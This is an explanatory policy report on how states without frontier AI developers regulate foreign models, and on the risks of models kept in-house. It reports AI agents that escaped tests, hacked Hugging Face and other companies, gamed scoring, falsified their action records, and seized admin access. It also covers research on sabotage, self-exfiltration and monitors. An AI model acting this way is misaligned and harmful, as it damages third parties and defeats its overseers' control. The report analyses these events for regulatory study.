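# Market-access regulation and the risks of unreleased frontier AI models built abroad

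## How countries without frontier developers regulate foreign AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models. Other governments usually encounter these models as finished products. They cannot license the developer, inspect its data centres or order it to stop training, because it operates on another state's territory. They can, however, set conditions on what a foreign company sells or supplies to their residents. This approach is called market-access regulation, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is its strongest example in AI.

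The main argument against relying on market-access regulation is that it binds a company only when a product enters the market. A model may be dangerous before then, while the developer is still training or testing it, so the rule can apply too late. If the developer keeps a dangerous model for its own use and never sells it, the rule doesn't apply at all.

The argument would have little force for most products. A badly wired toaster, for example, hurts people only after somebody has bought it and plugged it in. But in a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Such a system could do damage from its developer's own computers even if it was never sold, and a foreign government would then face the harm without having had a product to regulate.

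Only some governments without a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached) use market access to regulate foreign AI, so the argument's assumption that they do is only partly true. The European Union does, and South Korea has begun to. Most of the others have very little binding law that applies to model developers.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

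International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. States fairly often make rules about conduct abroad, usually on the ground that it has effects at home. For example, a competition authority may fine foreign companies for a cartel formed elsewhere if it raised prices for local buyers. States have much less power to enforce their rules abroad, because their officials cannot search an office, copy files or switch off a data centre in another country unless that country agrees.

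A rule on foreign conduct works only to the extent that the company has something within the regulator's reach, such as local revenue or customers it wants to keep. Selling into a market puts these within reach, so regulators tend to regulate foreign companies through the market even when their main concern is what happens before a product is sold. This approach can work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) credits access to the European market with changing the behaviour of large US technology companies, though it also describes regulation without domestic capability as "dependence management".

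South Korea's AI law shows the gap between the power to make rules for foreign companies and the power to enforce them. In a comparison with the European and Japanese laws, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, notes that the Korean Act covers activities abroad if they affect the Korean market or users in Korea. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026) asks in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* how the government can check compliance or respond to a breach when the company is not in Korea. The Act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm with a Korean address, and treats the representative's breaches in that role as the company's own. The Act's practical effect abroad therefore depends largely on the representative responding to the ministry.

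### The stages of a frontier model's life

A frontier model passes through roughly five stages, and market-access rules usually attach to the last two.

| Stage | What the developer does | Who uses the model | Usual position of market-access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Builds the model's abilities from very large amounts of data and computing power | Research staff | No product, so no trigger |
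| Testing | Measures what the model can do, looks for dangerous behaviour, tries out safeguards | Staff, sometimes outside evaluators | No trigger, though later duties may call for the results |
| Internal deployment | Puts the model to work in-house, for example on code or AI research | Staff and the company's other AI systems | Usually no trigger, though the wording of some laws leaves room for dispute |
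| Limited access | Opens the model to chosen customers or partners | A small outside group | Trigger if the group includes customers in the regulator's territory |
| Public release | Sells the model or publishes it | Anyone in the countries served | Rules apply in full |

The stages overlap in practice. A company can use an early version of a model while still testing it, and it can keep training a model that customers already use. Not every model reaches the last stage in the table.

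Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to deploy their strongest systems internally first and to keep a growing number internal, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. Their reasoning is mostly economic. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a system that can do part of their work is very valuable in-house. The leading company gains the most from such a system, which extends its lead and gives it a reason to reveal less to competitors. Internal deployment also creates a risk of loss of control, because a system that covertly pursues goals its developers never intended could gather access and resources while it works on the company's own research.

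AI models can also affect the outside world while they are being tested. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites July 2026 reports in which Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

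The table shows when a rule starts to apply, but a rule can require information about what happened earlier. Meat importers, for example, have to show how a foreign slaughterhouse treated the animal, even though the slaughter took place long before the meat reached the border. A law that applies only on sale can likewise require an AI developer to disclose what risks it looked for during training. The argument that such laws come "too late" is therefore somewhat overstated for models on their way to market, since a developer who expects to be asked about risks has a reason to look for them early. The argument still fully applies to harm that occurs before any sale and to models that stay inside the company.

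### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The best evidence on what these governments do is the survey by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the European Union and nineteen states that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The researchers used only primary texts (statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and pending bills) adopted or published by 30 July 2026. They coded each relevant provision under four headings: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation and verification of models, prohibitions and ways of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result.

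This produced 382 provisions in 101 legal and policy documents, along with 205 confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law that is in force. The European Union has 26 of those and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

Most binding rules apply to deployers, online platforms, courts and other bodies that regulators already supervised for other reasons, rather than to the companies that build models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding and 90 provide for self-assessment. Fewer than a third of the provisions on risk assessment apply before a model is released. Outside the European Union, no model provider has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

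Loss of control gets still less attention, even under the researchers' broad definition, which includes systems that resist oversight and systems that recursively improve themselves. Eleven risk-assessment provisions mention it, and the five that apply before release are all European. Tests of whether anyone can stop or override a system appear four times in the collection, in guidance from India and the Australian state of New South Wales.

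Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. The Act's list of articles, as published under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), supports the abstract. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification", which suggests assistance rather than a requirement, and the safety obligation is in Article 32. The team lacked working Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks, which may explain the discrepancy. On this reading, Korea requires some developers to assess and reduce risks but does not require them to have their models evaluated.

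The 22 percent figure also has limitations. It is a share of provisions, so a government can lower it by publishing a lot of guidance, without weakening any law. The survey excludes defence and national security. It records what texts require, which can differ from how companies behave. A Japanese expert, for example, told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, so the Act was likely to score well. These limitations don't change the basic picture much, because the gap between the European Union and most of the others is so wide.

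It is less clear whether the gap is a failure. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, whose case the survey sets out to test, argues that states without frontier developers have little hope of constraining frontier development and should focus on how people and firms use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these states already do, perhaps deliberately. Regulating use is a reasonable way to address fraud or fake sexual images, since the harm happens where the user is, but it does not address the risks of a model used only inside the company that made it.

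### South Korea

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the survey, apart from the European Union, with binding duties for providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products). Its AI Basic Act passed in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act concerns particular uses of AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the act, lists the areas that count as "high-impact", including drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan assessments.

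Article 32, the part that bears on frontier models, requires companies within its scope to identify, assess and reduce risks during development and operation, set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The duty therefore applies before release, but its scope is narrow. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), an article in the trade outlet ZDNet Korea, lists three conditions that a system must meet at once: at least 10^26 computing operations in training, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The European Union presumes large-scale risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, with no further conditions. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that would add deadlines, including seven days to report a serious incident and one month to report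 a material change or a new risk.

For foreign companies all this starts at the border. The US Commerce Department's guide for exporters, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, tells American firms to deal with the Act at market entry and not after launch. A company with no office in Korea must name a domestic representative if it passes any one of several thresholds:

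- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year

An earlier fine for ignoring an order from the ministry can also bring a company in.

Compliance has been slow. *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) reports that only Anthropic had completed the registration by 7 August 2026. Google had filed papers that still needed additions, and OpenAI had not finished. People in the industry said the companies were already talking to the ministry informally and saw no urgency in registering formally.

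The penalties give foreign AI companies little reason to hurry. The fine for failing to name a representative is a flat 20 million won, and Digital Today puts the maximum administrative fine under the Act at 30 million won. That maximum is roughly $20,000, or 0.003 percent of the revenue at which the duty to appoint a representative begins. The ministry has also suspended most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. A parallel rule for online commerce may be enforced sooner. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that the competition authority wants large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to name representatives by 21 January or risk an immediate investigation, but these representatives are meant to handle consumer disputes and regulatory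 inquiries.

The Act's effects test is a weak basis for regulating a model that an American company uses only in-house. Such a model has no Korean users, and it may have no visible effect on the Korean market until something has already gone wrong. The Act also defines the businesses it covers using the word "provide". In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reported a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won that a bank screening loan applicants with its own AI could argue that the Act does not apply, because it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. Kang did not endorse that reading and asked the government to rule it out. If a bank can make this argument even though its AI directly affects its customers, a foreign developer whose model has no customers can make it at least as easily.

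### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI law, but Schwab and colleagues count 44 provisions across sixteen documents, more provisions than in Japan or South Korea. The twelve binding provisions are all in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them places a duty on providers of general-purpose models. The one operative provision on incident reporting calls for firms to have a reporting procedure but does not call for them to report anything.

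Britain instead has technical capacity. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, attacks their safeguards, and measures how much a model would help someone planning serious harm. This work does not depend on a sale in Britain, so in principle it can start before the Korean rules would apply. But the institute has no statutory mandate, so a foreign developer that declined to take part would break no British law. The institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change a model, whatever the tests find.

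Australia was in a similar position when the survey closed, with 45 provisions and binding rules only for particular sectors. It has since announced a change of course. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, and the government later judged that it had received too little information about the incident. In November, as 김 reports, the government announced plans for a law with independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a dedicated regulator. The duties would fall on frontier companies that want to do business in Australia. The government has not yet settled the exact criteria, so it is unclear whether a company that sells one model in Australia would also be accountable for another that it keeps in its home country.

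## How a model that is never sold can cause harm in other countries

A company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

An unreleased model could harm people in other countries in four main ways. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers) could leave a test environment and interfere with outside systems. A model with goals its developer never intended could weaken later models or their safeguards while doing AI research. A model could copy itself elsewhere or run without supervision. Somebody could also steal the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and run it abroad. Agents have left test environments and interfered with outside systems several times in 2026. Evidence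 for the other three comes mostly from experiments and partial precedents.

### Why internal models may have fewer safeguards

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the systems that companies sell with the ones they use themselves. A company usually trains its product to refuse harmful requests, filters its output, and limits and logs what customers do with it. Internal users are employees, so managers can accept more risk for a more useful tool. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

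Internal systems may also be allowed to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. If something goes wrong, no customers, journalists or outside researchers are in a position to notice.

This comparison describes general tendencies without measuring them. In 2025 Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether developers ran their internal models with incomplete safeguards. OpenAI has since provided some. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the protections on its public products did not cover the internal test in which its agents broke into another company. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the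 model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A product's safety record may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in-house.

Developers have good reason to switch safeguards off during some safety tests, since they need to know what a model could do if somebody removed them. But a test without safeguards can be dangerous if the test environment isn't secure.

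### Agents that leave a test environment

A model can cause harm this way without being released, but only if it is skilled enough to reach and enter outside systems, the developer's containment fails, and nobody stops it in time. The model doesn't need a hostile aim, because trying too hard to pass a test is enough.

Two incidents in the spring of 2026 were early signs of the problem, though the events of July were much more serious. Fortune (2026) describes how an early internal version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a closed test environment and emailed a researcher, after staff had told it to try to get out. An internal OpenAI model that had been told to post test results on a company channel got around its restrictions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

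#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They improvised a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for material about the test.

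Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all of them from one another. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored.

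Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. A small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, running with reduced safeguards. On 19 July a third model, also internal-only, used material the earlier agents had left to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

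OpenAI's first statement described the main model differently, calling it "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The difference matters because a foreign regulator's influence before release depends on the developer planning to sell the model.

OpenAI's technical report and the accompanying post give the following timeline.

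| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents cause an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing | Security staff, but the leaders of the response don't see the significance of the messages |
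| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break in | Hugging Face detects an intruder it cannot identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI discovered that the agents had attacked another company about eight weeks after it first noticed their behaviour, and nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June decision to let the test continue. OpenAI had a system that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security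 team more than a day before the breach.

The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack sooner but couldn't trace it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had informed law enforcement but still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It considered two possibilities, a hijacked commercial model or a freely available one. A foreign government would have had the same problem if the victim had been in its territory.

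The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and misused a user's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

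Although Hugging Face, the main victim, has a large office in Paris, its headquarters are in New York, in OpenAI's home country. The incident is therefore direct evidence of harm outside OpenAI and only indirect evidence of harm abroad. But the agents chose Hugging Face for what it might hold, not for its location, so a company in Seoul or Berlin with the same data would have been just as attractive a target.

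#### What outsiders could learn

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, that almost everything known about the break-in comes from voluntary disclosure. When he wrote the article, OpenAI staff had already described the incident at a security conference on 5 August, and he understood that the agents' message board had been discovered only through an outage, about two months after it began. Until OpenAI's report of 26 August revealed the sighting in May and the alert in June, an expert who had closely followed the company's public statements lacked two of the facts that matter most in judging its conduct.

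The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They praised the company for sharing more than a thousand full records of what agents did and reasoned, but admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting decisions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months.

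California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers incidents of this kind.

#### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the earliest case dating from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake, so for much of the time they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

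One of the three models, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Programmers worldwide use that library, so the victims could have been in almost any country. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

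According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Three leading developers have now reported such incidents, so they are hard to blame on one company's carelessness. But they do not show that containment always fails. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that a later check of its recent internal tests of pre-release models found faulty settings but no case where a model had used them to compromise outside systems.

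### A misaligned model that does AI research

This route needs a longer chain of events. A model must first acquire a goal or habit that its developer did not intend. The developer must then let it work on the code, data or tests for other models, and human reviewers must miss the damage it does there. That damage must survive into a later model, which either causes harm itself or lacks a safeguard that would have prevented harm.

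Only the last step might require the company to release a model. If the company sells the later model abroad, market-access rules will apply to it, but the foreign regulator may be relying on test results that the earlier model corrupted.

Anthropic regularly assesses this possibility. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Mythos Preview model considers how an AI with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

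Most of the evidence comes from experiments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, then also hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that hid a code change or mislabelled a record. These results show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work or how often reviewers would catch it.

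The Hugging Face incident adds some evidence from outside the laboratory. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to influence a later model, but developers use such records to judge whether a model is safe.

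The incident also suggests that agents can keep bad habits after a repair. OpenAI's work on the system in early July wiped the first message board. Within days, agents that had been in training while that board existed built another by a different method.

Anthropic has become less confident about this kind of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic changed its estimate of the broader risk posed by misaligned models to "low". It explains in a later safety report that the change reflects greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, so the change doesn't represent a measured increase in sabotage.

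#### How much research AI already does

The danger depends partly on how much responsibility developers give their models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its main software. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low. It found that the model remained well below the ability of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. METR's test results were consistent with these findings. This is evidence that AI research does not yet run largely without people, and it suggests that staff still have chances to catch a harmful change. However, the assessment covers a released model, and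 Anthropic's internal models may be more capable.

Speed is also an imperfect measure of the risk. A model could damage one important safety test without making research any faster.

### A model that copies itself or runs unsupervised

A model would not need to be released to copy itself, but it would have to get hold of its own weights, move very large files out of the company unnoticed, and find powerful computers to run on. To keep running there, it would need money or stolen computing power and would have to avoid being shut down. A "rogue deployment", in which a model keeps running on its developer's own computers outside the developer's supervision, would be less demanding and would not require a release either. From there the model could attack systems in other countries over the internet.

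There is some evidence that models can take the first steps. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* summarises a METR report on frontier risks, supported by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that agents could secretly start limited rogue deployments, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation.

The July incident fits that assessment fairly well. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts inside the company's systems and used outside computers to stage their attacks. But activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the test runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that the attack depended on computing power OpenAI was providing. Once staff understood what was happening, they removed the accounts and shut the models down. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out in the three incidents it reported.

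So the evidence for this route is weaker than for agents escaping from tests. It matters because the developer could then no longer end the danger by switching off its own machines. The developer's home state might not be able to end it either if the copy were running abroad.

### Theft of the weights

A stolen model can cause harm in other countries even if the model itself does not misbehave. A criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or an employee has to copy the weights and find enough computing power to use them. The thief can then remove the safeguards and run the model from any country.

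A model's weights become worth stealing as soon as training has made it capable, whether or not the company plans to sell it. METR notes that the risk of theft is harder to reverse than the others. A company can withdraw a product or stop using a model internally, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as they exist. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped all use of its internal research model, but it still had to move the stored versions to restricted storage, delete other copies and start changing the encryption keys.

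In the closest case in 2026, outsiders gained access to a model but not to its weights. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reports that a handful of people used the restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's system, starting within days of its limited release in April. Anthropic had shared the model with a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. The group could not have used this route if Anthropic had kept the model entirely in-house, so a limited release can add to the risk, although a model can be stolen without one.

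### The gap between internal and public models

These risks matter more if companies keep their most capable models to themselves. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would increasingly do this, and there are now examples. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time.

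Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be holding Model 2 back because the model is specialised for internal work, because it is too dangerous to release, or because the company fears that a release would speed up other developers. Anthropic's own report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it came out.

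OpenAI has internal-only models too, including the two involved in the events of July. The one that regained administrator access on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, then the company's next model, but its later training was different. These cases don't show how far internal models in general are ahead of public ones.

If companies do hold models back for safety reasons, market-access rules will lose their hold on exactly the models that developers consider most dangerous.

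A model can be dangerous without being much larger than public models. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its training in persistence and collaboration set it apart. Neither model had its usual safeguards during the tests.

### The case for concentrating on released products

Most of the harm AI does today comes from products people can already use. Fraud, fake sexual images and bad automated decisions affect far more people than the test incidents of 2026 did. Regulators also have limited staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the European Union was adding 38 people to its AI Office to watch companies across the world, and that their concerns included sexually explicit material and fake photos and videos. On this view, a regulator should spend its time on harms it can see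 and has the power to stop.

This is a strong argument about priorities. METR itself accepts that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking. The damage from the 2026 incidents was also modest. The agents took data and credentials, and several organisations lost time and money, but there are no reports that anyone was physically hurt.

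The comparison is skewed, however, because harms from released products are easier to count. A released product has users who complain and researchers who test it, while an internal model has neither. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only because it reviewed old records after another company's disclosure. If it hadn't, the two victims it reached might still not know that an AI model had been in their systems.

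The two kinds of harm also need different responses. A regulator that discovers a dangerous product can order it off the market and prevent much of the remaining damage. Such an order could not have stopped OpenAI's internal research model, because it was never on any market. The case for dealing with unreleased models therefore depends less on the harm they have done so far than on how severe it could become as they grow more capable.

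## Whether the EU AI Act applies to a model used only inside a company

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment. Whether it applies to a model that a company builds and never sells depends on a few definitions, two exemptions for research and explanatory text in the preamble. Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has promised only to look at each case separately.

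The Act probably covers some internal models but not others. Coverage is most likely if a company's staff in the European Union use the model, or if the company depends on the model to supply a product there. A model that an American company uses only in the United States, for work that never reaches the EU, falls outside the Act even on a broad reading.

### What brings a company under the Act

The Act's current text dates from 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus amendments took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems, ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. The main conditions in *Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope, keep their 2024 wording. Lawyers writing since July also quote the testing exemption and the definition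 of a general-purpose model in their original wording.

| Provision | Who it covers | Link to the Union |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), AI systems | Companies that place a system on the market or put it into service | They do so in the Union |
| Article 2(1)(a), general-purpose models | Companies that place a model on the market | They do so in the Union |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority | They have an office or are located in the Union |
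| Article 2(1)(c) | Providers and deployers of AI systems based outside the Union | Somebody uses the system's output in the Union |

Article 2(1)(a) applies to foreign and European companies on the same terms if they place an AI system or model on the Union market or put a system into service in the Union. A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays (Articles 3(9) and 3(10)). It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or for its own use in the Union (Article 3(11)).

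The Act comes closest to mentioning internal deployment in the words "own use", but they apply only to AI systems. A model is the trained core of an AI product, and a system is the model together with the interface and tools that let people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around one of OpenAI's models. The Act covers a general-purpose model only if it is placed on the market. On a literal reading, a company that gives its Paris office a new AI system comes under the Act because of the system but not because of the model inside it.

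This asymmetry matters for loss of control because the duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks fall on providers of general-purpose models. The duties for AI systems depend mostly on what people use them for, such as hiring or medical care, so an internal coding assistant would be subject to few of them. Bringing an internal system under the Act therefore does little about loss of control unless the Act also covers the model.

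### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. According to Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum for a forthcoming legal commentary, Article 2(8) concerns work done on a model, such as measuring how well it can hack, while Article 2(6) concerns work done with a model, such as having it design a new training method. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-wrote the 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

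On this reading, the testing exemption ends when the company starts using the model, even if it never sells the model. But it is often hard to say when use begins. OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it, and an engineer can test a model and write code with it on the same day. Pistillo also finds it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers every step of development, from early experiments to the last rounds of training.

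The scientific exemption applies only if research is the sole purpose of both building the model and using it. Under Recital 25, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, the Act still covers any other AI system, even one used for research. The recital also exempts "product-oriented" research, but only until the company places the resulting system on the market or puts it into service.

The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which relaxes some rules for scientific research on less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. REACH treats research aimed at developing a product differently, and that research can take place at full production scale. In AI, scientific research might include work on a small model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study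 deception. Developing a more efficient way to train the company's next product would be product-oriented.

Pistillo admits that the analogy has problems. Some pure science projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and EU data protection law takes a broad view of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work. Still, a frontier developer would find it hard to show that an internal research model has no commercial purpose when discoveries made with it go into the next product. Showing this would be easier for a model that the company keeps for safety experiments.

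The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains another exclusion, for models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. This might keep the Act from covering AI that does AI research. The wording could refer to research on the model, as in Article 2(8), but it could also describe a model that does research for its developer. It also omits the word "sole", which Recital 97 includes. The word "before" fits a model that will later be placed on the market better than one that never will be. A model that stays in-house can be read as permanently "before" the market, and so permanently excluded, or as a case the drafters did not consider.

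However, the exclusion does not cover ordinary business uses inside a company, such as handling payroll or writing code for a commercial app.

### The two rules in Recital 97

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo cites judgments of the EU's Court of Justice on both points. Much of the argument about internal models depends on Recital 97, which contains one rule that favours coverage and another that limits it.

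Under the Act's integration rule, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and then places that system on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use, so this rule could extend the Act to models used only inside a company.

The duties for models "in any case" do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

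In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that state the limiting rule in reverse, by saying when internal use does count as placing a model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. Most are ways of reaching customers, such as an app, a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). The last is internal use that is essential to a product or service the company offers to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this rule.

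The guidelines are not binding, and a court could reject them, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They are also the clearest official statement that a company can place a model on the market without giving any customer access to it. Whether a model used only inside a company counts as placed on the market then depends largely on what "essential" means.

### The case for coverage

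Pistillo sets out four ways to bring an internal AI system under the Act. Under the simplest, an American developer that gives staff in its European offices access to an internal system is supplying it for its own use in the Union. The definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between employees and customers. The company also can't easily claim that internal work isn't the system's "intended purpose", because the provider decides what that purpose is.

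Pistillo makes a more ambitious argument, that giving employees access also places the system on the market. The definition requires a commercial activity, but the supply can be free. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a separate EU regulation from 2023 also includes use in a trader's own business. Even so, few people would describe letting a colleague use a program as placing it on the market. Pistillo acknowledges this, and that his argument would erase most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

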